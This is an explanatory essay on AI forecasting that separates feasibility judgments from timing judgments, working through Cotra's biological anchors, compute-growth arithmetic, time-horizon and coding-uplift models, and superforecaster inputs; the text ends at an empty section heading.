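# Judging Whether an AI Capability Can Be Built and Judging When It Will Exist

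## What is the difference between judging that an AI capability can be built and judging when it will exist?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often combine two different judgments. A feasibility judgment is a claim that someone could build a capability with stated methods and resources, such as existing techniques and enough computing power, whether or not anyone does. A timing judgment is a claim about the date by which the capability will exist, or about the probability that it will exist by some date.

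Judging when an AI capability will exist is different from judging that it can be built, because building an advanced AI system takes more than technical knowledge. Companies train current systems by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the numbers until the network does its task well. Someone has to pay for the chips, a small number of factories have to make them, and managers have to decide to use them for this project rather than another. Machine learning researchers study the training, but most of them don't study funding, chip manufacturing or how companies choose between projects.

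### Six statements about one capability

One example of an AI capability is taking a topic in machine learning, picking a question, running the experiments and writing a paper that reviewers at a good conference would accept, all without human help. Someone who says that AI "can do that" or "will do that" might mean any of six things.

| Statement | Does it need a date? | Whose choices does it assume? |
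|---|---|---|
| No law of physics forbids such a system | No | Nobody's |
| Known methods would produce it, at some amount of computing power | Only the date that fixes which methods count as known | Nobody's |
| The best-resourced lab could build it within a year if it chose to | Yes, since labs' resources change | The lab's choice to build it, granted for the sake of argument |
| It exists inside a lab | Yes | Those of the people who fund and build it |
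| The lab has released it | Yes | Also the lab's choice to publish or sell, and any government's power to stop it |
| Researchers everywhere use it | Yes | Also those of universities, journals and thousands of individual users |

Physics allows at least one kind of machine that can write papers, since human brains are physical objects and some people write papers. This is easy to establish but nearly useless for planning.

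"Known methods" here means techniques that researchers have published or used by the time of the judgment, applied at any scale. The claim that a capability can be built with known methods can therefore be false one year and true the next, because somebody invented a missing technique in between. A capability can also arrive when predicted even though the earlier judgment that known methods were enough was wrong, if the lab that built it needed a technique nobody had when the judgment was made.

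The one-year statement is harder to classify because it sounds like a judgment of feasibility alone but also depends on funding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines "feasible" in nearly the same words. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. The phrase "if it chose to" sets aside the lab's decision about whether to build this particular capability, but not the decisions that determine the lab's resources. The best-resourced lab of 2028 will have whatever chips and money investors have given it by then. Anyone who answers "when will this become feasible?" is therefore forecasting budgets as well as methods, perhaps without noticing.

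Questions about a capability's existence and later stages involve more choices, and the facts are also harder to observe. A release is public, but a system that exists only inside a company may stay unknown to outsiders for months, so a forecast of when it will exist can come true before they can check it.

A system can exist only if it is feasible, so the chance that the paper-writing system exists by a given year is the chance that it is feasible by then, multiplied by the chance that someone has built it given that it is feasible. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a researcher correctly puts the first factor at 0.9, but guesses 0.5 for the second when the true figure is 0.9. She will forecast a 45% chance instead of 81%, and the whole error will come from misjudging whether people would build the system. She could instead make a conditional forecast, which holds only if a stated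 assumption does, such as that no government or company deliberately slows the work. This replaces the guess about other people's choices with an assumption, which is reasonable as long as readers see it.

### The quantities that the judgments use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is a rough measure of a project's size, and it connects the technical question to the financial one because operations cost money.

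Scaling laws are the reason anyone thinks compute can support a prediction. Researchers have found that as training compute grows, a model's error on its training task (guessing the next word of a text, say) falls along a smooth curve, commonly written as

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the removable error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A lab can fit the curve on cheap runs and predict the error of an expensive one before paying for it. The curve gives the error and nothing more, though. Whether a model with that error can write a decent paper is a separate matter, and somebody has to supply the link from experience or from tests on smaller models. A good deal of the judgment in a feasibility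 judgment goes into that link.

Training methods also improve over time, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes less compute. This is called algorithmic progress. If better techniques cut the compute needed to a quarter of what it was in some base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP performs as well as a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the old techniques. The run's effective compute is then 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A capability's compute requirement is the training compute it would need with the algorithms of a stated base year.

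A researcher can state a feasibility judgment precisely by estimating the compute a capability requires, such as how many FLOP a paper-writing system would take with this year's algorithms. This estimate doesn't depend on a date or anyone's budget. To predict when the system will exist, the researcher also needs to forecast how fast effective compute will grow.

The Brier score is a standard measure of the accuracy of timing judgments. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of five events, four of which happen, scores 0.04 on each of those four and 0.64 on the fifth, for an average of 0.16.

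Feasibility judgments are hard to score this way. A dated forecast can be marked right or wrong once its date arrives. The claim that known methods would work with *some* amount of compute can be confirmed if somebody succeeds, but a failed run can't refute it, because a larger run might still work. Stating how much compute is needed partly solves this problem, because a failed run of that size would be evidence against the claim, though somebody would still have to pay for the run.

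### Exploratory engineering

The idea of settling what is possible while leaving the date open is older than the current wave of AI. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for proposing that machines could one day build objects with atomic precision, called it exploratory engineering. In an account quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he says the method resembles conceptual design, the first phase of ordinary design work, but has a different purpose. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, it leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product.

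Drexler's favourite example is the rocket. Early in the twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking or engineering experience to build a large space vehicle. But engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate fairly well how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be. This was enough to make those who studied the matter confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, working alone, had reached this conclusion by 1903 with a design that burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen. According to a Fourmilab review of one of Drexler's later books, Tsiolkovsky did not know how to build the engines, tanks or guidance system.

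The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equations. No one could have calculated that delay from the equations, because it depended on wars, state budgets and a Soviet programme to build long-range missiles.

Drexler treated the two questions separately in his technical book *Nanosystems*. Its table of contents lists an appendix on method, which covers how to establish upper and lower bounds on what devices can do, and a section on development time in the last chapter. Drexler also called the activity in that appendix "theoretical applied science", and Nanotechnology Now describes it as a bridge between science and engineering.

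Readers have sometimes confused the two judgments, and the economist Robin Hanson thought that Drexler himself had. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that physical law allows manufacturing with atomic precision and praised the engineering, but he objected that Drexler's method gives almost no information about speed. The same physics is consistent with technology growing at today's rate for a few more centuries until it reaches the physical limits, or with growth slowing tenfold and continuing for millennia. Drexler's book nonetheless treated the change as likely to come suddenly and perhaps soon, without arguing for either. Hanson guessed that the field had covered 10 to 30% of the distance in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and so had one to three centuries to go. That estimate is crude, but it is based on a rate of progress, which the physics doesn't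 provide.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records that Drexler did not expect desktop "nanofactories" within ten years, but thought a well-organised and properly focused research effort could possibly achieve them in that time. The first is a judgment about timing and the second is a judgment about feasibility. They differ, even though they concern the same machine and the same ten years, because the feasibility judgment assumes that people would organise their work in a particular way. The ten years ended in January 2025 without a nanofactory, as he expected. His feasibility judgment remains untested, since nobody is known to have mounted such an effort.

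I think the method carries over to AI only in part, judging by what made the rocket case strong.

Tsiolkovsky had a theory connecting fuel and mass to orbit, so he could calculate the outcome without building a rocket. Machine learning has no such theory. Its scaling laws describe patterns measured in models' error, and researchers have to use extrapolation and experience to judge from that error whether a model could produce a finished research paper. When a researcher says that known methods would suffice for some capability, the claim is therefore usually weaker than the same claim about rockets.

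### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute brought the distinction into the argument over AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with techniques like today's. In the introduction, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, they sort predictions by difficulty. They consider it relatively easy to see that the laws of physics allow something and to predict that someone will eventually do it, but say that the exact date has historically been much harder to get right. They decline to give a date for superintelligence.

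Their easy call goes further than Drexler's method does. He asked what physics allows, and they add that somebody will build it, which is a prediction about people even though it has no date. That prediction needs some reason to think the thing will eventually be worth its price to someone. The Fourmilab review mentions a good counterexample: with unlimited funds and a few decades, engineers could surely build a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, but nobody has, and it would be odd to call it only a matter of time. For AI, the commercial reasons to build are obvious, so the prediction looks much safer. But they wrote their book to persuade people to choose otherwise, so they can't regard it as certain.

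### The claim to test

Many people therefore find it natural to think that AI researchers are reliable about what can be built and unreliable about when it will exist. In its strongest form, the claim is that researchers should do well on the first judgment and no better than an informed outsider on the second. The argument is that researchers know the methods and learn from their own experiments whether a system fails because it is too small or because the approach is wrong. A date depends on other facts that their work doesn't teach them, such as how much investors will spend, how many chips factories will produce, and whether a company's leaders will use those chips for this capability or hold back a finished system.

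Grace and colleagues raise a similar concern about the AI researchers they surveyed. They write that familiarity with the technology puts these researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, but that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and so might lack general forecasting skill "or expertise in non-technical factors". This is a caution, not a finding. Not knowing about budgets would make only the dates less reliable, while poor forecasting skill, such as giving 95% to things that happen 70% of the time, would affect any judgment expressed as a probability, including one about feasibility.

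An older version of the claim treats "possible" and "impossible" differently. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints a remark from October 2000, attributed to the chemist Richard Smalley, that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Arthur C. Clarke's first law has the same slant. If Smalley was right, scientists' judgments of feasibility deserve trust only when they are positive. According to the same page, Smalley himself said eleven months later that self-replicating nanobots are simply not possible.

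The most direct evidence against the strong claim would be feasibility judgments that turn out to be wrong. Researchers might say that known methods will never reach some capability, and then a lab soon reaches it mainly by applying those methods at greater scale. Or researchers might say that known methods are enough, and then a well-funded attempt fails.

Good timing judgments would also weaken the claim, but a low Brier score alone would not show that the judgments were good. Someone who gives 5% to each of ten events, one of which happens, scores about 0.09 while knowing only that most things don't happen soon. A fair test compares researchers' forecasts with those of other people on the same questions, such as superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments), or with a line drawn through past data.

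When a forecast gives only a date, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether the forecaster misjudged feasibility or only timing. Suppose a researcher said in 2018 that a paper-writing system would arrive in 2040, and a lab built one in 2024. If she had also estimated that it would take 10^25 FLOP with 2018 algorithms, and the lab's effective compute was about that, then she understood the technology but underestimated how quickly funding would grow. If she had said that no amount of compute would be enough without a new theory of reasoning, and the lab used only existing methods, then her date was wrong because she misjudged feasibility.

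## How is a judgment about what can be built turned into a date, and when does that fail?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to turn a compute requirement into a date. She wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defines in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She measures that impact as a tenfold speed-up in growth, from an economy that doubles about every 25 years to one that doubles every two and a half.

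Cotra estimated the year in which a single project might be able to get enough compute to train transformative AI, rather than trying to calculate directly when such AI would exist. This is close to estimating when the best-resourced lab could build it if it chose to.

### Estimating the compute requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative system by 2020, so Cotra had no measurement of how much computation it would take. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and tried to work out how much computation went into "training" it. Because "training" a brain can mean several things, she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

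| Anchor | What Cotra assumes the training compute equals | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with the brain's processing power but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
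| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback taking up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback taking up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The medians come from a visual summary of the report by Epoch AI, an AI research group. Astral Codex Ten's blog review, *Biological Anchors*, swaps the weights that the summary gives the short and long horizons, but both sources give the three neural network anchors a combined 65%. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

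The lifetime and evolution anchors are calculated by multiplication. For the lifetime anchor, a brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to reach 32, which gives 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra raised the figure to 10^28, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 operations a second for each animal, treating every animal as a nematode worm.

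The neural network anchors depend much more on knowledge of machine learning. Their formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). Cotra centred her estimate of F on 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the network, about 3 × 10^14. K and α are constants from measured scaling laws, which relate the size of a network to the amount of data it needs. H, the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

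Cotra illustrates the horizon, H, with a system that answers customer service calls. H might be the length of a call, a few minutes, but she suspects it is much shorter, because much of the learning is in producing sensible English, and a single word is enough to show a mistake. H might be much longer for a transformative system. Natural selection shaped some human abilities over generations lasting years, and training might need feedback on the same timescale to reproduce them.

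She called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The requirement is proportional to H, so raising H from one second to 10^9 seconds multiplies the requirement by a billion. Biology doesn't settle which value is right. Choosing one requires a judgment about how AI systems learn, and people who train them ought to have better intuitions about that than economists.

### From the requirement to a year

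Cotra then forecast three quantities that determine how much a project can do. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that she modeled each as a curve that rises at a steady rate and later flattens, and multiplied the three together.

The first was the price of compute. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She put the most expensive published training run at about $1 million, expected spending on a run to reach $1 billion by 2025, and assumed it would double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She chose that cap because the Manhattan and Apollo projects took around 0.5% of American output and she thought AI would be worth more. For algorithmic progress, she assumed the compute requirement would halve every two to three years, with a total reduction of between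 10-fold and 100,000-fold depending on the anchor.

For a rough version of the calculation, suppose the requirement is 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020. By 2040 the price of compute has halved eight times. At the middle of Cotra's range, better algorithms have also halved the requirement eight times. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of 2^16, about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion, while the largest budget has grown to about $180 billion. In 2039 the cost would have been about $266 billion and the budget $128 billion, so 2040 is the first year in which someone can afford it.

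Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements at once, using curves that flatten, whereas the growth in this example continues. According to Epoch AI's summary, she found an 8% chance that the compute is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. She adopted 2050 as her own median because a round number suggests less precision. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would by then have found other routes. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040.

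### What an error in each estimate costs

In general form, the date is the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ compute requirement

The left side is the effective compute of the largest run anyone can afford. If it grows by a constant factor g every year, the wait is

wait in years = log(gap) / log(g)

where the gap is the compute requirement divided by the effective compute of the largest run today.

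Suppose a capability needs 10,000 times more effective compute than today's largest run. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and the wait is 3.4 years. If growth in training compute slows to 1.5x a year and algorithms still improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 4.5x a year and the wait is 6.1 years.

If the researcher's estimate of the gap is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by 0.85 years when spending and better algorithms produce growth of 15x a year, and by 1.5 years when growth slows to 4.5x. A large technical error therefore has a small effect on the date while growth is fast.

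An error in the growth rate changes the wait in proportion to its length instead of adding a fixed amount. In the example, the slower growth adds 2.7 years when the gap is ten-thousandfold, and would add 6.8 years if the gap were ten-billionfold. Mistakes about growth therefore affect forecasts of distant capabilities much more than forecasts of near ones.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* supports the 3x for algorithms, reporting that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. The 5x for training compute may be too high. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports Epoch's figures as 3.6x for training compute and 3.0x for algorithms, which together make effective compute grow 10.7x a year. At that rate, the 10,000-fold gap takes 3.9 years to close, and a tenfold error in the compute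 requirement shifts the date by just under a year.

Cotra had expected much slower growth. Her rates for the years after 2025 multiply out to about 2.5x a year, though Astral Codex Ten puts her expectation at 3.6x. *Takeoff speeds update* gives about 2.5x for a later model that Tom Davidson built on hers, and about 12x when it replaces his inputs with Epoch's data. The sources agree that growth was several times faster than Cotra or Davidson assumed.

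Most of Cotra's error was in algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten finds that she and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, the two inputs that depend most on investors and chip makers. But they assumed algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. In the rough calculation above, changing only the algorithmic gain to 3x a year moves the date from 2040 to 2031.

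This conflicts with the idea that researchers understand the technology but misjudge spending. Algorithmic progress is a technical matter, though predicting its rate is different from knowing which methods work. Cotra had also warned that she had spent the least time on this component of her forecast. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built.

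Nobody can tell yet whether Cotra's compute requirement was accurate. Astral Codex Ten remarks that the choice of anchor barely matters, because keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the model's date. That is because this anchor lies near the middle of her weighted mix. But choosing the short horizon instead of the long one changes the requirement by a factor of 100,000, equivalent to more than twelve years of growth at 2.5x a year or about five at 10.7x. Astral Codex Ten also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers and that this matches current opinion, but that match doesn't show the date is right.

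### Setting the requirement from measured progress

Forecasters no longer have to base their estimates on the human brain, because AI systems now do enough real work for researchers to measure their progress. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses this approach to forecast when an Automated Coder will exist, meaning an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build human-level AI.

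The model starts from the time horizons of AI systems, which the research organisation METR measures on software tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length means the time skilled humans take on the task. The forecasters extend METR's trend, guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and convert it into the effective compute needed to reach it. This number serves the same purpose as Cotra's 10^33.

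The model then projects effective compute forward. It allows for slower growth as companies run into limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment, and for faster growth as AI systems take over more of the research. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a distribution of dates.

The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the trend. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, preferred a trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, because he expects AI to eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. If each doubling took the same amount of effective compute and his other settings were unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive five years later, in 2034. That date would move up to 2030 if horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they had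 recently. METR's data can't yet show which trend is right.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, since it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecasters trust the coding uplift method most.

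The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If an Automated Coder needed 32x instead, the wait would be about 25 months, so a 60% error in the requirement would shift the date by less than four months.

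An error in the estimate of current uplift matters more, and estimates vary widely even though researchers can survey the companies involved. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x on average, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low. If the doubling time stays the same, starting from 4x shortens the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.04x lengthens it to nearly four years.

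The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Cotra's median of 2052 had also been close to other forecasts. When Astral Codex Ten reviewed her report, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was also 2052, and a survey of AI experts gave 2062. By 2026 most of the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so the earlier agreement was weak evidence that those dates were right.

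These forecasts hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that the group made explicit in August.

The AI Futures Project also concedes that effective compute is undefined until someone chooses how to measure performance, because algorithmic progress refers to a fixed level of performance. Cotra's mistake shows that this choice matters. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by the end of the 2010s, and later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Algorithmic progress might be 3x a year for one capability and 1.5x for another.

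The growth rate in the formula depends on the capability and on how people measure it, so a forecaster cannot look up one purely economic figure and apply it to any capability. Choosing the rate well takes some technical knowledge. The group adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability is becoming harder to defend.

### Will the methods stay the same?

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's whole approach in a December 2021 essay, which Astral Codex Ten's review quotes at length. One of his examples was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when computers would match the brain's processing power. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that you can't infer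 how much one needs from how much the other uses. He compared this to expecting human-level AI once computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on about 20 watts.

Yudkowsky's other argument applies to any compute requirement, whatever its basis. Cotra estimated how much compute transformative AI would require with 2020 algorithms, then assumed that this amount would fall steadily as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky expected the eventual builders, at least if they succeed around 2040, to use methods that nobody knew in 2020 and that use compute differently, rather than more efficient versions of the 2020 methods. If Cotra's picture were right, he argued, a programmer limited to 2006 techniques should be able to write a program that plays Go at professional level using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat a world champion. He thought this was plainly false.

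Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that computation is a better guide than electricity because AI performance has systematically improved as computation has increased. He would have taken a forecast from power consumption seriously if performance had improved with power in the same way. He also thought it was too confident to expect a new paradigm by 2040 when deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

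Carl Shulman argued that compute deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He also thought more compute helps researchers find new methods, since they can run more experiments and try ideas that only work at scale. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range of compute within which adding more helps, with steeply falling returns beyond it, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range.

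Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern engine. Modern algorithms would have let someone win in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware looks much more important. But algorithms look more important if the goal is to reach the 2015 standard, because the old algorithms basically can't get there with any realistic amount of hardware.

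A forecaster in 2020 was like someone who had the 1995 program and wanted the strength of a 2015 one. Xu argues that transformative AI built with 2020 algorithms may need astronomically more compute than Cotra estimated, or that no finite amount may be enough. Even so, Cotra's method can give a reasonable date if researchers keep finding methods that continue the trend. But her compute requirement is then a point on a trend line, and not strictly a judgment about what could be built with known methods.

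Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review finds that scaling laws have largely held and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred. The closest was around 2024, when labs began giving models much more computation while they answer a question, and time horizons started growing faster. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, though he had expected a new paradigm to be the likely reason. His argument could also have supported a later date, because a new paradigm might need more compute, as deep learning did compared with what Moravec imagined.

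### Is "enough compute" a real claim?

The claim that known methods would work "with enough compute" is hard to refute and nearly always true, so it rules out almost nothing unless it specifies an amount. In principle, a computer could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and the theoretical design AIXI would excel at almost any task with infinite computation, but no one could run either.

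The conversion formula makes the problem worse because it gives a date to every capability with a finite compute requirement, as long as effective compute keeps growing. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model mostly amounted to the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper and denser chips, would continue. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful for calculating when the compute will arrive.

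The reply is fair as long as the requirement is a number and growth has a limit, and Cotra supplied both. She capped spending at 1% of American GDP, which is about $200 billion and would be about $2 trillion in 2100 at 3% growth a year. If a dollar then buys a million times more compute than in 2020, this pays for roughly 2 × 10^35 FLOP, and better algorithms could raise the effective total to roughly 2 × 10^36 to 2 × 10^40. The evolution anchor's median requirement of 10^41 is higher than that. Because the model can place some requirements beyond this century, the dates it gives for others are informative.

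### When AI speeds up AI research

Turning a judgment about what can be built into a date involves treating the requirement and the growth rate as independent, so that a forecaster can estimate each separately. This fails if the capabilities AI gains along the way change how fast it improves.

Suppose again that a capability needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The wait is four years. Now suppose that an AI able to do most AI research arrives at 100 times today's effective compute, and that growth then speeds up to 100-fold a year. The wait is two years for that AI and one more for the capability, three in total. If the research AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute instead, the total is three and a half years. A judgment about what it takes to build the research AI therefore changes the growth rate used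 to forecast the other capability, even though that judgment isn't about money or chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether automation would have this effect. Much depends on r, the returns to research effort. AI systems that do research can improve their successors, which adds research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

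Several things could get in the way of an explosion. Experiments need compute, and researchers don't know whether experiments need proportionally more of it as models grow. Some tasks may resist automation, training runs can take three months or longer, and useful data may run short. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. They say that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

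Davidson had already included this feedback in a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His model needs an estimate of the compute required for each level, because reaching the first affects how quickly the world reaches the second.

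It is a separate question whether the feedback is strong enough to matter before AI can fully automate research. In its earlier model, the AI Futures Project assumed large speed-ups from partial automation. In the December 2025 version, it assumed smaller ones and accounted for diminishing returns, and together these changes moved the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. For capabilities well short of full automation, it may therefore be reasonable to estimate the requirement and the growth rate separately. But this approximation is getting worse. In August 2026, the group dropped its assumption that AI research was moving only as fast as it would with human labour alone, because AI had started to speed the work up noticeably.

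### Dates without a view on methods

A forecaster can also get a date by extrapolating a trend, without judging whether current methods are enough to build the capability. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If they double every 170 days, AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1x a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031.

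A forecaster has to consider methods again to explain why the trend should continue. If time horizons have grown because companies bought more compute, they will grow more slowly when the buying slows, and Redwood's author expects compute scaling to slow near the end of those four years. A new technique could make time horizons grow faster. The AI Futures Project notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has plateaued. It thinks AI could be an exception because AI can in principle do everything, which is itself a feasibility judgment.

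Getting a date from a trend also requires deciding what level of capability is enough. Kokotajlo wondered whether AI could automate coding with a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, or nearly five years at Redwood's rate. Data on past horizons can't show which threshold is right, so forecasters have to judge what an AI that can do month-long tasks would still be unable to do.

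## How much do money, chips and company decisions move the date?

The Forecasting Research Institute replaced the economic guesses in Cotra's model with forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see how far the date moved. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity made forecasts about those threats and the trends behind them. A few of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model.

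*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' median answers, but kept Cotra's range of compute requirements. This moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and lowered the chance that someone could afford the compute by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

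| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

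Spending growth made the biggest difference. Spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows about 9% a year, from $35 million in 2024 to about $130 million in 2040 and $300 million in 2050. On Cotra's path, the largest budget in 2040 is about $180 billion, roughly 1,400 times more. The figures differ so much because Cotra asked what a company would pay for a transformative system and worked backwards to the cost of a training run, while many of the tournament's forecasters estimated what runs cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier.

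The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra only on algorithms, the most technical of the inputs. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 0.75 years, which was closer to their forecast than to hers. The comparison is loose because the tournament asked only about classifying images, and Cotra's figure allowed for transformative AI being a harder target.

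The tournament can't show whether AI researchers forecast these inputs better than other people, because too few AI specialists answered the relevant questions for a separate analysis. Hadshar's "expert" figures therefore also include specialists in biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. The experts' answers tended to be about ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, yet they mostly gave similar dates when put into her model.

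The superforecasters' own forecasts were much later than the model's, even when the model used their inputs. With those inputs, the model produced about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median forecasts for the same date were 13% for cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour and 3.75% for a year in which the world economy grew more than 15%. Some of the gap must come from doubts unrelated to budgets, such as whether that much compute would be enough, or whether such AI would transform the economy. But the answers weren't consistent enough to say how much, since the superforecasters gave growth of that size a lower chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070.

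### Who came closer on spending?

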